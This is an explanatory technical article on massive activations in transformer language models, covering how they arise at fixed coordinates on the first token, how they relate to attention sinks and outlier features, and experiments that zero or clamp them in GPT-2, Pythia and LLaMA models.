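# Massive activations in transformers: their size, their fixed coordinates and their concentration on the first token

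## What massive activations are and how they differ from ordinary activations

A massive activation is a number inside a trained transformer that is thousands of times larger than the numbers around it. Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, represent each piece of their input as a long list of numbers, most of them close to zero. In LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, the largest value in a middle layer can reach about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Massive activations appear at the same few places in the list whatever the text, and mostly on the first word or symbol of the input. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and documented it in model families from GPT-2 to LLaMA-3. They also found that setting four of these values, out of millions, to zero stops LLaMA-2-7B from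 working as a language model.

### The residual stream and the blocks that write to it

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks), and a lookup table turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. The smallest GPT-2 has $d = 768$; LLaMA-2-7B has $d = 4{,}096$. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA-2-7B. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and neither block replaces the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds it on. The running total for a token is that token's residual stream. If $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors of all tokens after layer $\ell$, a table of tokens by coordinates known as the hidden state, then

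$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $F_\ell$ is everything the two blocks of layer $\ell$ contribute. Written out in full, a hidden state is the initial vectors plus the sum of all block outputs so far. So a number that one block writes into a coordinate stays there until a later block writes its opposite. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, measured how much the middle layers of LLaMA and Qwen models add to the coordinates that hold massive activations. The additions were typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the massive values already there.

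Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. Each layer runs several attention heads side by side, and each head computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad j \le i,$$

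with $d_{\text{head}}$ the length of the query and key vectors. The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The restriction to $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which stops a token from drawing on tokens that come after it. The division is the softmax, and it forces the weights of each token to add up to exactly one. Both rules give the first token an odd position. It can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same whatever text follows, and it is the only token to which every other token can attend.

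The feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector from $d$ numbers, typically to three or four times as many, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to $d$ numbers.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, coined the term "attention sink" for a token, usually the first, that collects a large share of attention regardless of its content. They argue that a head must distribute a total weight of one even when no token is relevant, and that training settles most easily on the first token because all later tokens can attend to it. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, add the condition that the token must also carry little information. Sinks and massive activations usually occur on the same tokens, but a sink is a pattern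 in the attention weights, while a massive activation is a number in the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed each independently by changing how they built and trained their models.

### Normalisation, and why large values can persist

Before a block reads the residual stream, most current language models normalise it. The commonest method is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm:

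$$\bar{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}.$$

The $g_i$ are learned scales, one per coordinate. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and the Pythia models use, differs from RMSNorm mainly in subtracting the mean first. RMSNorm's output does not depend on the overall size of its input, so multiplying the whole vector by ten does not change the output.

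When one entry of a vector is enormous, this normalization shrinks all the others. If 4,096 coordinates all equal 0.2 and every learned scale is 1, the root mean square is 0.2 and each coordinate comes out as 1. If one coordinate is then raised to 2,600, the root mean square rises to about 40.6, that coordinate comes out as 64, and the other 4,095 come out as roughly 0.005. Doubling the large value to 5,200 halves the other outputs but leaves its own at 64, because no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ before the learned scales apply.

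When a token's vector is normalised before the next block, a massive activation almost erases the vector's other contents. In one example from Sun, Chen and colleagues, the word "Who" and a newline character, though unrelated as text, both carried massive activations and became extremely similar after normalisation.

Where the normalisation stands matters as much as what it computes. The original transformer normalised the sum itself after every block, so that an oversized vector went back to a standard size before the next block read it. Most later language models use the pre-norm design instead:

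$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h)).$$

In a pre-norm model, each block reads a normalised copy of the stream, and the stream itself keeps its raw values. This explains how values above 15,000 can occur in LLaMA-2-70B despite its normalisation layers, which surprised Sun, Chen and colleagues. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) argues that large size has almost no effect on the forward pass, because the blocks respond to a vector's direction far more than to its length. The arithmetic above suggests that this holds only once a coordinate already dominates, since the first jump from 0.2 to 2,600 changes the direction completely. Size does matter in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters during training. There, normalisation divides the gradient by roughly the root mean square of the vector, so a token with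 a very large vector passes back a much weaker signal.

### The working definition

In the literature on massive activations, an activation is a single number in a hidden state, identified by its layer, token and coordinate. In deep learning, the word also often means the output of a single neuron, but here it excludes such outputs inside the attention and feed-forward blocks.

Sun, Chen and colleagues give a "loose but broad" definition: an activation is massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times or more the median absolute value in its hidden state. The definition uses absolute values because massive activations can be positive or negative; both are negative in LLaMA-2-13B. The table gives their measurements for one hidden state in each of three models, including Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, and shows each value as a multiple of the median.

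| Rank by absolute value | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2,622 (13,100×) | 1,264 (3,200×) | 7,100 (23,700×) |
| 2nd | 1,547 (7,700×) | 781 (2,000×) | 5,296 (17,700×) |
| 3rd | 802 (4,000×) | 51.0 (130×) | 1,014.5 (3,400×) |
| 4th | 477.3 (2,400×) | 50.5 (130×) | 467.8 (1,600×) |
| 5th | 156.9 (780×) | 47.1 (120×) | 302.8 (1,000×) |
| 10th | 45.7 (230×) | 43.5 (110×) | 182.8 (610×) |
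| 100th | 10.6 (53×) | 16.6 (42×) | 90.8 (300×) |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The distinction is clearest in LLaMA-2-13B, where two values are far larger than the rest and the second is fifteen times the third. In LLaMA-2-7B, the fifth value passes the first threshold but not the second, and Sun, Chen and colleagues count four massive activations there. Mixtral's fifth value is right at the second threshold. The ratios are approximate because the medians are given to only one digit. A median of 0.2 could be anything between 0.15 and 0.25, so the top ratio for LLaMA-2-7B could be anywhere from about 10,500 to 17,500.

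Massive activations are rare as well as large. A hidden state of LLaMA-2-7B contains about 40,000 activations for a short sentence and nearly 17 million for a text of 4,096 tokens, but in both cases no more than four are massive.

The definition is based only on size, so any pattern in which coordinates, tokens or layers are involved is an empirical finding. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list five patterns that recur across models and prompts: massive activations appear only in intermediate layers, in few coordinates and on few tokens; the affected coordinates become large together; and the ratios between them stay almost fixed.

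### Why the thresholds are a convention

Sun, Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds of 100 and 1,000 because they pick out the conspicuous values in the models they examined, most of which have billions of parameters. Neither number comes from the theory of transformers. Later authors replaced "at least or around" with a strict inequality, and then found models that it does not fit.

The clearest misfit comes from Pythia, a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI trained at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, found top values well below 100 in the smallest model, at only 83 times the median. The corresponding ratios were 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest. On the 2024 definition the smallest model has no massive activations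 at all. Yet it shows the same pattern at a lower level: a few values tower over the rest, persist across inputs and keep to particular coordinates. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues therefore dropped both thresholds and followed the ratio of the largest activation to the median,

$$r_\ell = \frac{\max |h_\ell|}{\mathrm{median}\, |h_\ell|}.$$

The ratio of the largest activation to the median works across model sizes, but it can rise while the largest activation shrinks. If the largest value falls from 400 to 300 during training while the median falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio rises from 2,000 to 3,000. McClendon and colleagues observed this in their training runs, and they warn that confusing the ratio with the activation's size is the easiest way to misread the phenomenon. Papers also differ in how they calculate the median. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues take it over all tokens in the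 hidden state, whereas McClendon and colleagues take it over the coordinates of the sink token alone, so their ratios are not directly comparable even though they have the same name.

Without thresholds, a study that follows the largest value in each hidden state will always find something to follow, because every hidden state has a largest value. To address this, McClendon and colleagues report a measure they call isolation, which is the largest ratio between neighbouring values when the sink token's coordinates are sorted by size. An isolation near 1 means that the values decrease gradually from the largest down, while a high isolation means that a small group is much larger than the rest. Pythia-410M's isolation rises from near 1 at the start of training to about 17 at the end. A rough version of the same calculation, using the first five values for each model in the table above, which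 mixes tokens, gives 15 for LLaMA-2-13B, about 5 for Mixtral and 3 for LLaMA-2-7B. By this measure, LLaMA-2-13B has the most distinct massive activations of the three models, even though they are the smallest.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly. It reports massive activations outside transformers, including in a small network that classifies handwritten digits and in ResNet18, a convolutional image classifier. Its training plots track the sum of the three largest activations, but a value can be among the three largest in its network without coming near 1,000 times the median. In ResNet18 the large values also grow gradually from layer to layer and have no clear point of origin, unlike those in LLaMA-2. They may be related to the massive activations in language models, but the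 shared name does not establish that they are.

Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, applied the 2024 definition to models from several developers. They found no massive activations in the open model OLMo-2-7B, although its predecessor OLMo-7B has them. In Google's Gemma-3 models, some values exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number that the common 16-bit format float16 can hold, so they become infinite in that format. In some models, setting values that meet the definition to zero does little harm, so meeting the definition does not by itself show that an activation is important.

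### Outlier features

Engineers trying to shrink language models found a different kind of large value two years before massive activations were named. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to run models with 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers, which halves the memory. The simplest scheme multiplies a whole table of activations by 127 divided by its largest absolute value, then rounds. One large entry makes the rounding less precise for all the others. If the largest value is 60, an activation of 0.2 becomes about 0.42 and rounds to zero.

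Dettmers and colleagues traced the accuracy loss from 8-bit arithmetic to what they called outlier features. A feature here is one coordinate across all layers and tokens, and it counts as an outlier if its absolute value is at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens. These thresholds are also conventions, though better justified than most. The accuracy loss disappeared once they handled every coordinate with values of 6.0 or more separately. They set the two percentages so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would contain exactly one outlier feature.

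If the hidden state is pictured as a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, an outlier feature is a column with large entries in many rows, while a massive activation is a single cell. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues counted about 150,000 outlier values for a sequence of 2,048 tokens. These values were all in six coordinates and affected around three quarters of the tokens. The figure of 6.0 for outlier features is also far smaller than the 2,622 for a massive activation. Part of that difference arises because Dettmers and colleagues measured the inputs to the matrix multiplications, which in a pre-norm model are mostly normalised copies of the raw stream.

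A coordinate could still be enormous on the first token and moderately large on many others. Sun, Chen and colleagues checked for this in LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. They applied the test of Dettmers and colleagues, also requiring a coordinate to pass it on more than 90 of 100 sequences, and found 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model. None of them was a coordinate that holds massive activations. This is partly because the test requires large values on at least 6% of tokens, or about 246 in a text of 4,096, so one or two extreme values cannot qualify a coordinate by themselves. But the check also shows that the massive coordinates in these two models are not large across ordinary tokens.

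Models depend on outlier features, just as LLaMA-2 depends on its massive activations. When Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier coordinates (at most seven) to zero, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 600 to 1,000%. Setting seven random coordinates to zero raised it by about 0.1%.

Later papers often fail to distinguish massive activations from outlier features. For example, McClendon and colleagues call massive activations the principal obstacle to low-precision training and inference, and cite the 2022 work on outlier features among their evidence. The confusion does less harm in engineering practice than one might expect. The 8-bit method of Dettmers and colleagues keeps a coordinate in 16-bit form if any of its values exceeds 6.0, which is a looser rule than their test for outlier features. A coordinate with a single massive activation would therefore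 also stay in 16-bit form, provided that the value is still above 6.0 after normalisation.

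## GPT-2: large values that come from the first position

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, has massive activations on the starting token only. Researchers noticed them in 2021 while working on other problems, three years before they had a name. Their origin is easiest to trace in GPT-2, which stores a learned vector for every position in the text. The large values develop from the vector for the first position.

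### Rogue dimensions

A common way to check whether a model treats two words alike is to compare their vectors by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It is a sum over coordinates, so each coordinate's contribution can be calculated separately. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated these contributions for GPT-2 small and three other models, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text in sequences of 128 tokens. In GPT-2 small, the top three coordinates accounted for 81% of the average similarity at layer 11 and 97% at layer 12. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, any three would account for 0.4%. Timkey and van Schijndel called such dominant coordinates rogue dimensions.

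They also noticed that these coordinates depend strongly on position. In layers 2 to 11, the average similarity between tokens that came first in their sequences was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. Looking back at this work in 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues put the values in GPT-2's rogue dimensions at up to 3,000. They also credit Heimersheim and Turner with observing in 2023 that the norm (the length) of the first token's vector grows much faster than the norms of the others.

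Rogue dimensions and massive activations overlap but are not the same. Of 500,000 random pairs from 128-token sequences, only about 30 would consist of two first tokens, so the shares of 81% and 97% describe ordinary tokens. The rogue coordinates must therefore be moderately large on nearly all of those tokens, much as outlier features are, whereas the values near 3,000 occur on only one token per sequence.

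While studying pruning, the deletion of parameters that a model doesn't need, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found a handful of coordinates that are essential to models, which they reported in *BERT Busters*. In a GPT-2 with 770 million parameters, they zeroed the weights and biases through which the feed-forward blocks write to one coordinate, in all layers at once. The loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose from 3.0 to 3.2. Doing the same to six coordinates multiplied the perplexity by more than 300. They chose the coordinates by how much removing them damaged the model, not by the size of the activations, so some of the six may not have massive activations.

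Timkey and van Schijndel seem to report the opposite. In GPT-2's final layer, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the model's predictions. But they zeroed one coordinate at a time, and only in the last four layers, after most of the attention heads had already used the values. Their result suggests that GPT-2's output does not depend much on any single rogue coordinate in the last layers, but it does not show how much the middle layers depend on these coordinates.

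### Three coordinates and their course through the layers

In GPT-2 small, the massive activations are at coordinates 138, 378 and 447. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, and Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, both identify these three. As Sun, Chen and colleagues describe for language models in general, the values emerge in the early layers, stay roughly constant through most of the middle ones and disappear in the last.

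Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements of Euclidean (straight-line) distance between vectors give a better idea of which layers the large values dominate. They removed the three coordinates with the highest variance and calculated how much of the variation in the original distances the remaining 765 explained. The proportion was 0.975 at layer 1, 0.783 at layer 2, 0.257 at layer 3 and 0.002 at layer 9. One large value per sequence is enough to produce this effect, since a coordinate that holds 3,000 on one token in 128 and almost nothing on the rest has a standard deviation of about 264. When they removed only one coordinate, the proportion stayed above 0.97 until the last layer, presumably because the other two still set the first token apart.

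The proportion returns to 0.974 at layer 11, which is hard to reconcile with values near 3,000 there unless more coordinates had become large on the first token by then. The paper also reports identical numbers for removing three and five coordinates in every layer of every transformer, so at least one column may contain an error.

The larger versions of GPT-2 behave the same way. Sun, Chen and colleagues tracked the three largest activations through all four sizes, which have 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers, and found the same rise, plateau and fall. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) plots the hidden states of the same four models and shows that the large values stay in the same coordinates from layer to layer. The coordinate numbers do not carry over from one size to another, because OpenAI trained the models separately and their vectors range in length from 768 to 1,600.

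### From a position embedding to three large values

Before its first layer, GPT-2 adds a learned embedding $e_i$ for each token to a learned embedding $p_i$ for its position. The first token's input therefore always includes $p_1$, whatever that token is. Many later language models have no learned position embeddings, so their massive activations must arise in another way, as they do in LLaMA-2-7B.

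Ran-Milo and colleagues followed $p_1$ into the feed-forward block of layer 1. They define the effective positional encoding of position $i$ as

$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = \mathrm{FF}_1(p_i) + p_i,$$

where $\mathrm{FF}_1$ is that feed-forward block. For the first position, most of the 768 entries of this vector are close to zero, while coordinates 138, 378 and 447 each lie more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. That is close to the most extreme result possible. Squared deviations measured in this way add up to 768 over the whole vector, so three coordinates at 15 or more take up at least 88% of the total.

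The definition is an approximation because it leaves out the token's own embedding, the normalisation and the first attention block. To test it, Ran-Milo and colleagues ran tokens through the feed-forward block with and without their position embeddings and compared the difference with the EPE. At the first position, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.99. When they included the normalisation and the attention block, as in the real model, the median fell to 0.76. Timkey and van Schijndel's objection also applies to these similarities. Three coordinates are so dominant that a high similarity mainly shows that the same three are large in both vectors.

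The Euclidean distances above suggest that much of the values' growth to 3,000 happens in layers 2 and 3, and a criterion in standard deviations does not show that layer 1 produces all of it. Ran-Milo and colleagues also observe that later feed-forward blocks process the position signal similarly, though more weakly. They cite an earlier analysis by Dial (2025) that traced the growth of one of these coordinates to an early feed-forward block. The safest reading is that layer 1 determines which coordinates become large and the next few layers bring them to full size.

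The large values then attract attention through a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query. If $x_i$ is the normalised vector of token $i$, each head computes

$$q_i = W_q x_i + b_q, \qquad k_j = W_k x_j + b_k,$$

where the biases $b_q$ and $b_k$ are learned and do not depend on the text. Multiplying out the product of query and key gives four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_q x_i)\cdot(W_k x_j) + (W_q x_i)\cdot b_k + b_q\cdot(W_k x_j) + b_q\cdot b_k.$$

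The two terms with $b_k$ are the same for every token $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The term $(W_q x_i)\cdot(W_k x_j)$ compares the contents of the two tokens. The term $b_q\cdot(W_k x_j)$ depends on token $j$ alone, so it makes that token more or less attractive to all later tokens by the same amount. Written coordinate by coordinate, it is

$$b_q\cdot(W_k x_j) = \sum_{c=1}^{768} (W_k^{\top} b_q)_c \; x_{j,c}.$$

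A coordinate adds a lot to this sum if both its activation and its weight $(W_k^{\top} b_q)_c$ are large. In layers 4 to 11, Ran-Milo and colleagues found systematically larger weights at coordinates 138, 378 and 447 than elsewhere. They also found that the key computed from $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ points strongly in the direction of the query bias, while the keys from all other positions point away from it. A later token's attention is therefore biased towards the first position before the token's own content has any influence.

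### Interventions on the circuit

Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed the circuit one part at a time in GPT-2 small. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, school mathematics problems and programming tasks. They measured the average attention that tokens 21 to 40 give to the first position, across all heads in layers 4 to 11. This average would be 0.034 if attention were spread evenly.

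| Change to the model | Attention to first position | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| First token's own embedding set to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| First position embedding replaced by the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| All position embeddings removed | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| EPE directions of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Raw position directions of 1 and 2 swapped | 0.557 | 99.0% |
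| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Key weights at 138, 378 and 447 set to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Key weights at three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 | 100% |

The sink depends much more on the first token's position embedding than on its token embedding. Blanking the token embedding changes almost nothing, but replacing the position embedding with that of the second token removes the sink. Swapping the EPE directions of the first and second positions moves the sink to the second position, and attention to the first falls to the level of an even spread. Swapping the first position with others gives similar results.

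The swap of raw position directions is a weaker control than it looks. Both swaps take the part of the first feed-forward block's output that lies along one position's direction and redirect it along another's. If the output has only a small component along the raw embedding $p_1$, the swap changes very little, and the sink would survive in any case. The swap also leaves the raw embedding itself in the residual stream, because GPT-2 added it before layer 1.

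Several of the other changes leave much of the sink in place. Nearly two thirds of it remains when the keys are computed without the three coordinates, so the massive activations cannot be the only marker of the first position. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that secondary contributors remain to be found. All ten rows measure attention rather than the size of the activations, so the interventions only indirectly support the claim that the large values come from the position embedding. The direct evidence for that claim is the EPE calculation.

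No part of this circuit is necessary for sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also develop in models without query biases, in models without feed-forward blocks and in models without positional encoding. Massive activations are not inevitable in GPT-2's design either, since they did not form when Sun, Chen and colleagues retrained it with explicit attention biases.

### Clamping the coordinates in three models

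Li's intervention is more drastic. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Llama-3-8B (a Meta model from 2024), Li held each model's three coordinates with massive activations, at every layer, at either zero or the median for that layer.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410M | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamped coordinates | 138, 378, 447 | 130, 357, 966 | 788, 1384, 4062 |
| Attention to first token, before and after | 0.547 → 0.550 | 0.640 → 0.713 | 0.675 → 0.049 |
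| Loss, before and after | 3.8 → 8.3 | 3.4 → 9.2 | 3.2 → 14.1 |
| Layers by which the large values precede the sink | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In Llama-3-8B, clamping removes the sink but changes little else in the attention pattern. Tokens' attention to themselves falls only from 0.047 to 0.044, and their attention to the preceding token from 0.046 to 0.040. The attention that had gone to the first token spreads thinly over the text. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the sink remains. All three models still stop predicting text competently, and Llama-3-8B's loss of 14.1 is worse than the 11.8 from guessing uniformly over its vocabulary. Clamping three random coordinates instead raised the loss by at most 0.18.

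Li also compared where the large values and the attention sink appear, using the layer with the largest jump in the first token's maximum activation and the layer with the largest jump in attention to that token. The large values appear before the sink in GPT-2 and Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama-3-8B. This counts against the idea, which Li set out to test, that repeated attention amplifies small differences until they become massive activations. The attention matrices could also amplify such differences only about sixteenfold, too little to explain the size of the values. Appearing earlier does not mean that the large values cause the sink, since clamping them leaves the sink unchanged in GPT-2, where they precede the sink by the most layers.

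The result for GPT-2 appears to contradict Ran-Milo and colleagues, who cut the sink to 65.2% by zeroing the key weights at the same three coordinates. Normalisation may explain the difference. Suppose three of the first token's coordinates hold 3,000 and the other 765 hold values around 3. The standard deviation is then about 190, and LayerNorm shrinks the other values to about 0.016. Zeroing the key weights leaves them that small. Clamping the three coordinates in the residual stream reduces the standard deviation to about 3, which makes the other values some sixty times larger after LayerNorm. Any trace of the first position in those values would then be strong enough to maintain the sink. RMSNorm rescales in the same way in Llama-3-8B, so the remaining coordinates in that model presumably carry no trace that the heads can use. Clamping the coordinates while holding the normalisation factor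 fixed would test this explanation.

Li attributes the difference between the models to their architecture, arguing that models with RMSNorm and full rotary encoding, which marks position by rotating each entire query and key, direct attention to the sink through a few coordinates, while models with LayerNorm do so elsewhere. Three models are too few to establish that. Llama-3-8B is also about twenty times the size of Pythia-410M, and it lacks the query biases found in GPT-2 and Pythia, which account for much of the sink in Ran-Milo and colleagues' circuit. Any of these differences could explain the result. The sample was also small, at eight sequences of 128 tokens.

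Li clamped the coordinates for every token, and in GPT-2 a few coordinates are moderately large on ordinary tokens too. If the clamped coordinates are among these, part of the rise in loss from 3.8 to 8.3 may come from those ordinary values rather than the massive activations on the first token. Li also concludes that LayerNorm models have "no comparably fragile channel" that compression methods would need to protect. That may hold for the sink, but a loss of 8.3 or 9.2 after clamping three coordinates doesn't suggest that the model is robust.

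### Distorted measures of similarity and size

The large values have already misled researchers studying what language models represent. In 2019 Ethayarajh reported that the vectors for any two words in GPT-2's final layer are almost perfectly similar, which suggested that all the model's vectors lie in a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates caused most of this similarity. When they removed the five that contributed most, average similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four models they tested.

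They found the same problem in comparisons with human judgement. For 1,894 words, they averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, then checked whether words that people rate as similar also had similar vectors. In GPT-2's final layer, the raw vectors matched the ratings poorly, but after correction they matched about as well as those from the middle layers. The raw result alone would seem to support the common belief that late layers lose word meaning. Averaging does not remove the effect of massive activations. If a word stands first in just one of 200 sentences, a value of 3,000 there shifts the word's average at that coordinate by 15.

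The correction that worked best was standardisation. For each coordinate it subtracts the mean $\mu_i$ over a body of text and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in GPT-2's final layer, where the rogue coordinates also vary widely from token to token. Ranking the coordinates by value and comparing the ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardisation.

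If the text sample includes first tokens, standardisation nearly removes the affected coordinate from comparisons between ordinary tokens. A single value of 3,000 in every 128 tokens raises $\sigma_i$ to about 264, so differences of a few units between ordinary tokens shrink to around 0.01. Leaving out the first token before computing $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ avoids this, but standardisation is still needed because the rogue coordinates also dominate cosine similarity between ordinary tokens.

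The first token also distorts averages of vector length. In a 40-token text where the first token has a norm of 3,000 and the others have norms of 100, the mean is about 172, though no token has a norm close to that. A plot of mean norm by layer would then largely show how three coordinates of the first token rise and fall.

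## LLaMA-2-7B: four large values and what the model does with them

LLaMA-2-7B has massive activations even though it lacks the two components that direct attention to the first token in GPT-2, a stored vector for the first position and a learned constant added to the queries. It needs no position vector because it marks position by rotating queries and keys. No text produces more than four massive activations, so their effects are easiest to follow in this model.

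### Two coordinates and two tokens

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each through the model. The massive activations appeared at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on two tokens: the starting token and the first full stop or newline. A text therefore has four massive activations, or two if it contains no full stop or newline. The pattern is the same when a BOS token precedes the text and in the version Meta fine-tuned for chat.

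The values appear after layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then vanish. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the feed-forward block of layer 2 produces them and the feed-forward block of layer 31 removes them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

The size of the values barely depends on the text. Across the 100 texts, the largest activation averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. Both standard deviations are 5.5% of the size of the mean. An activation at the top 1% mark averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6, several times the size of its mean.

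Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest why the large values appear at these tokens, though they did not test the explanation. Every training text has a starting token, and every later token can attend to it. Full stops and newlines carry little meaning, so the model loses little by overwriting their contents. The large values don't appear until layer 2, which would give other tokens time to pick up whatever meaning is there.

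In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) give a more specific explanation for the starting token. Using texts of 64 tokens, they counted the attention heads in which a given token receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average. In LLaMA-2-7B without a BOS token, the first token exceeded this threshold in 93% of heads and the 16th in 0.7%. When they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer, as the causal mask already forces the first token to do, the percentage of heads rose to 84% for the 16th token, and massive activations formed on it. Making the change only in the early layers had most of the same effect.

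A BOS token can be an attention sink even when it isn't first. When Kiya and colleagues swapped it with the 16th token, it was a sink in its new position in 76% of heads, while the ordinary word now in first position was a sink in 92%. They leave open whether self-attention also explains the massive activations on the first full stop.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

To test whether the model depends on these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations in the hidden state after layer 2 with fixed numbers and let the remaining 30 layers run as usual. They made the change only once, so a later layer could write the values back. They measured perplexity on three text datasets and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests, with no worked examples in the prompt.

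| Massive activations | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | PG-19 perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |

An infinite perplexity is presumably a numerical overflow, so it shows only that the predictions were very bad. The accuracy is more informative because it can be compared with random guessing. Three of the five tests offer two answers and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would average about 40%. Without its massive activations, LLaMA-2-13B did about as badly on the tests (37.50%), but its WikiText perplexity stayed finite, at 5,729.

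As a control, they zeroed an equal number of activations close to the median, and performance did not drop. This control is weak because changing 0.2 to zero hardly changes the vector, and almost any model would work about as well afterwards. It shows little more than that LLaMA-2-7B doesn't fail whenever four activations are zeroed.

The model collapsed when the massive activations were set to zero, but its predictions did not get worse when they were replaced with an average taken from other texts. If the activations carried information about the text, averaging would have destroyed it and made predictions worse. The model therefore needs the values to be present but makes no visible use of their variation from text to text, as one would expect of a bias, a constant like those that GPT-2 adds to its queries and keys. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations are "fixed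 but important biases".

The values are constant, but their positions in the sequence can vary. They appear at the starting token, which is always first, and at the first full stop, which may be the fifth token or the fiftieth.

### How two tokens become the same vector

The next block normalises the hidden state before processing it. In the hidden state that Sun, Chen and colleagues tabulate, the four largest absolute values are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.3. They do not list which token each value belongs to, but 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547, and 802 is 1.68 times 477.3. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the ratio between massive coordinates is almost the same on every token that has them, so the first two values very probably belong to one token and the last two to another.

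With $d = 4{,}096$ and the small entries left out, the root mean square of the token with the larger pair is

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{2622^2 + 1547^2}{4096}} \approx 47.6.$$

Dividing each entry by this number gives its value after RMSNorm, before the learned scales are applied. For the other token, the root mean square is about 14.6.

| | Token with the larger pair | Token with the smaller pair |
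|---|---|---|
| Massive values | 2,622 and 1,547 | 802 and 477.3 |
| Root mean square | 47.6 | 14.6 |
| Massive values after normalisation | 55.1 and 32.5 | 55.0 and 32.7 |
| An ordinary entry of 0.2 after normalisation | 0.004 | 0.014 |

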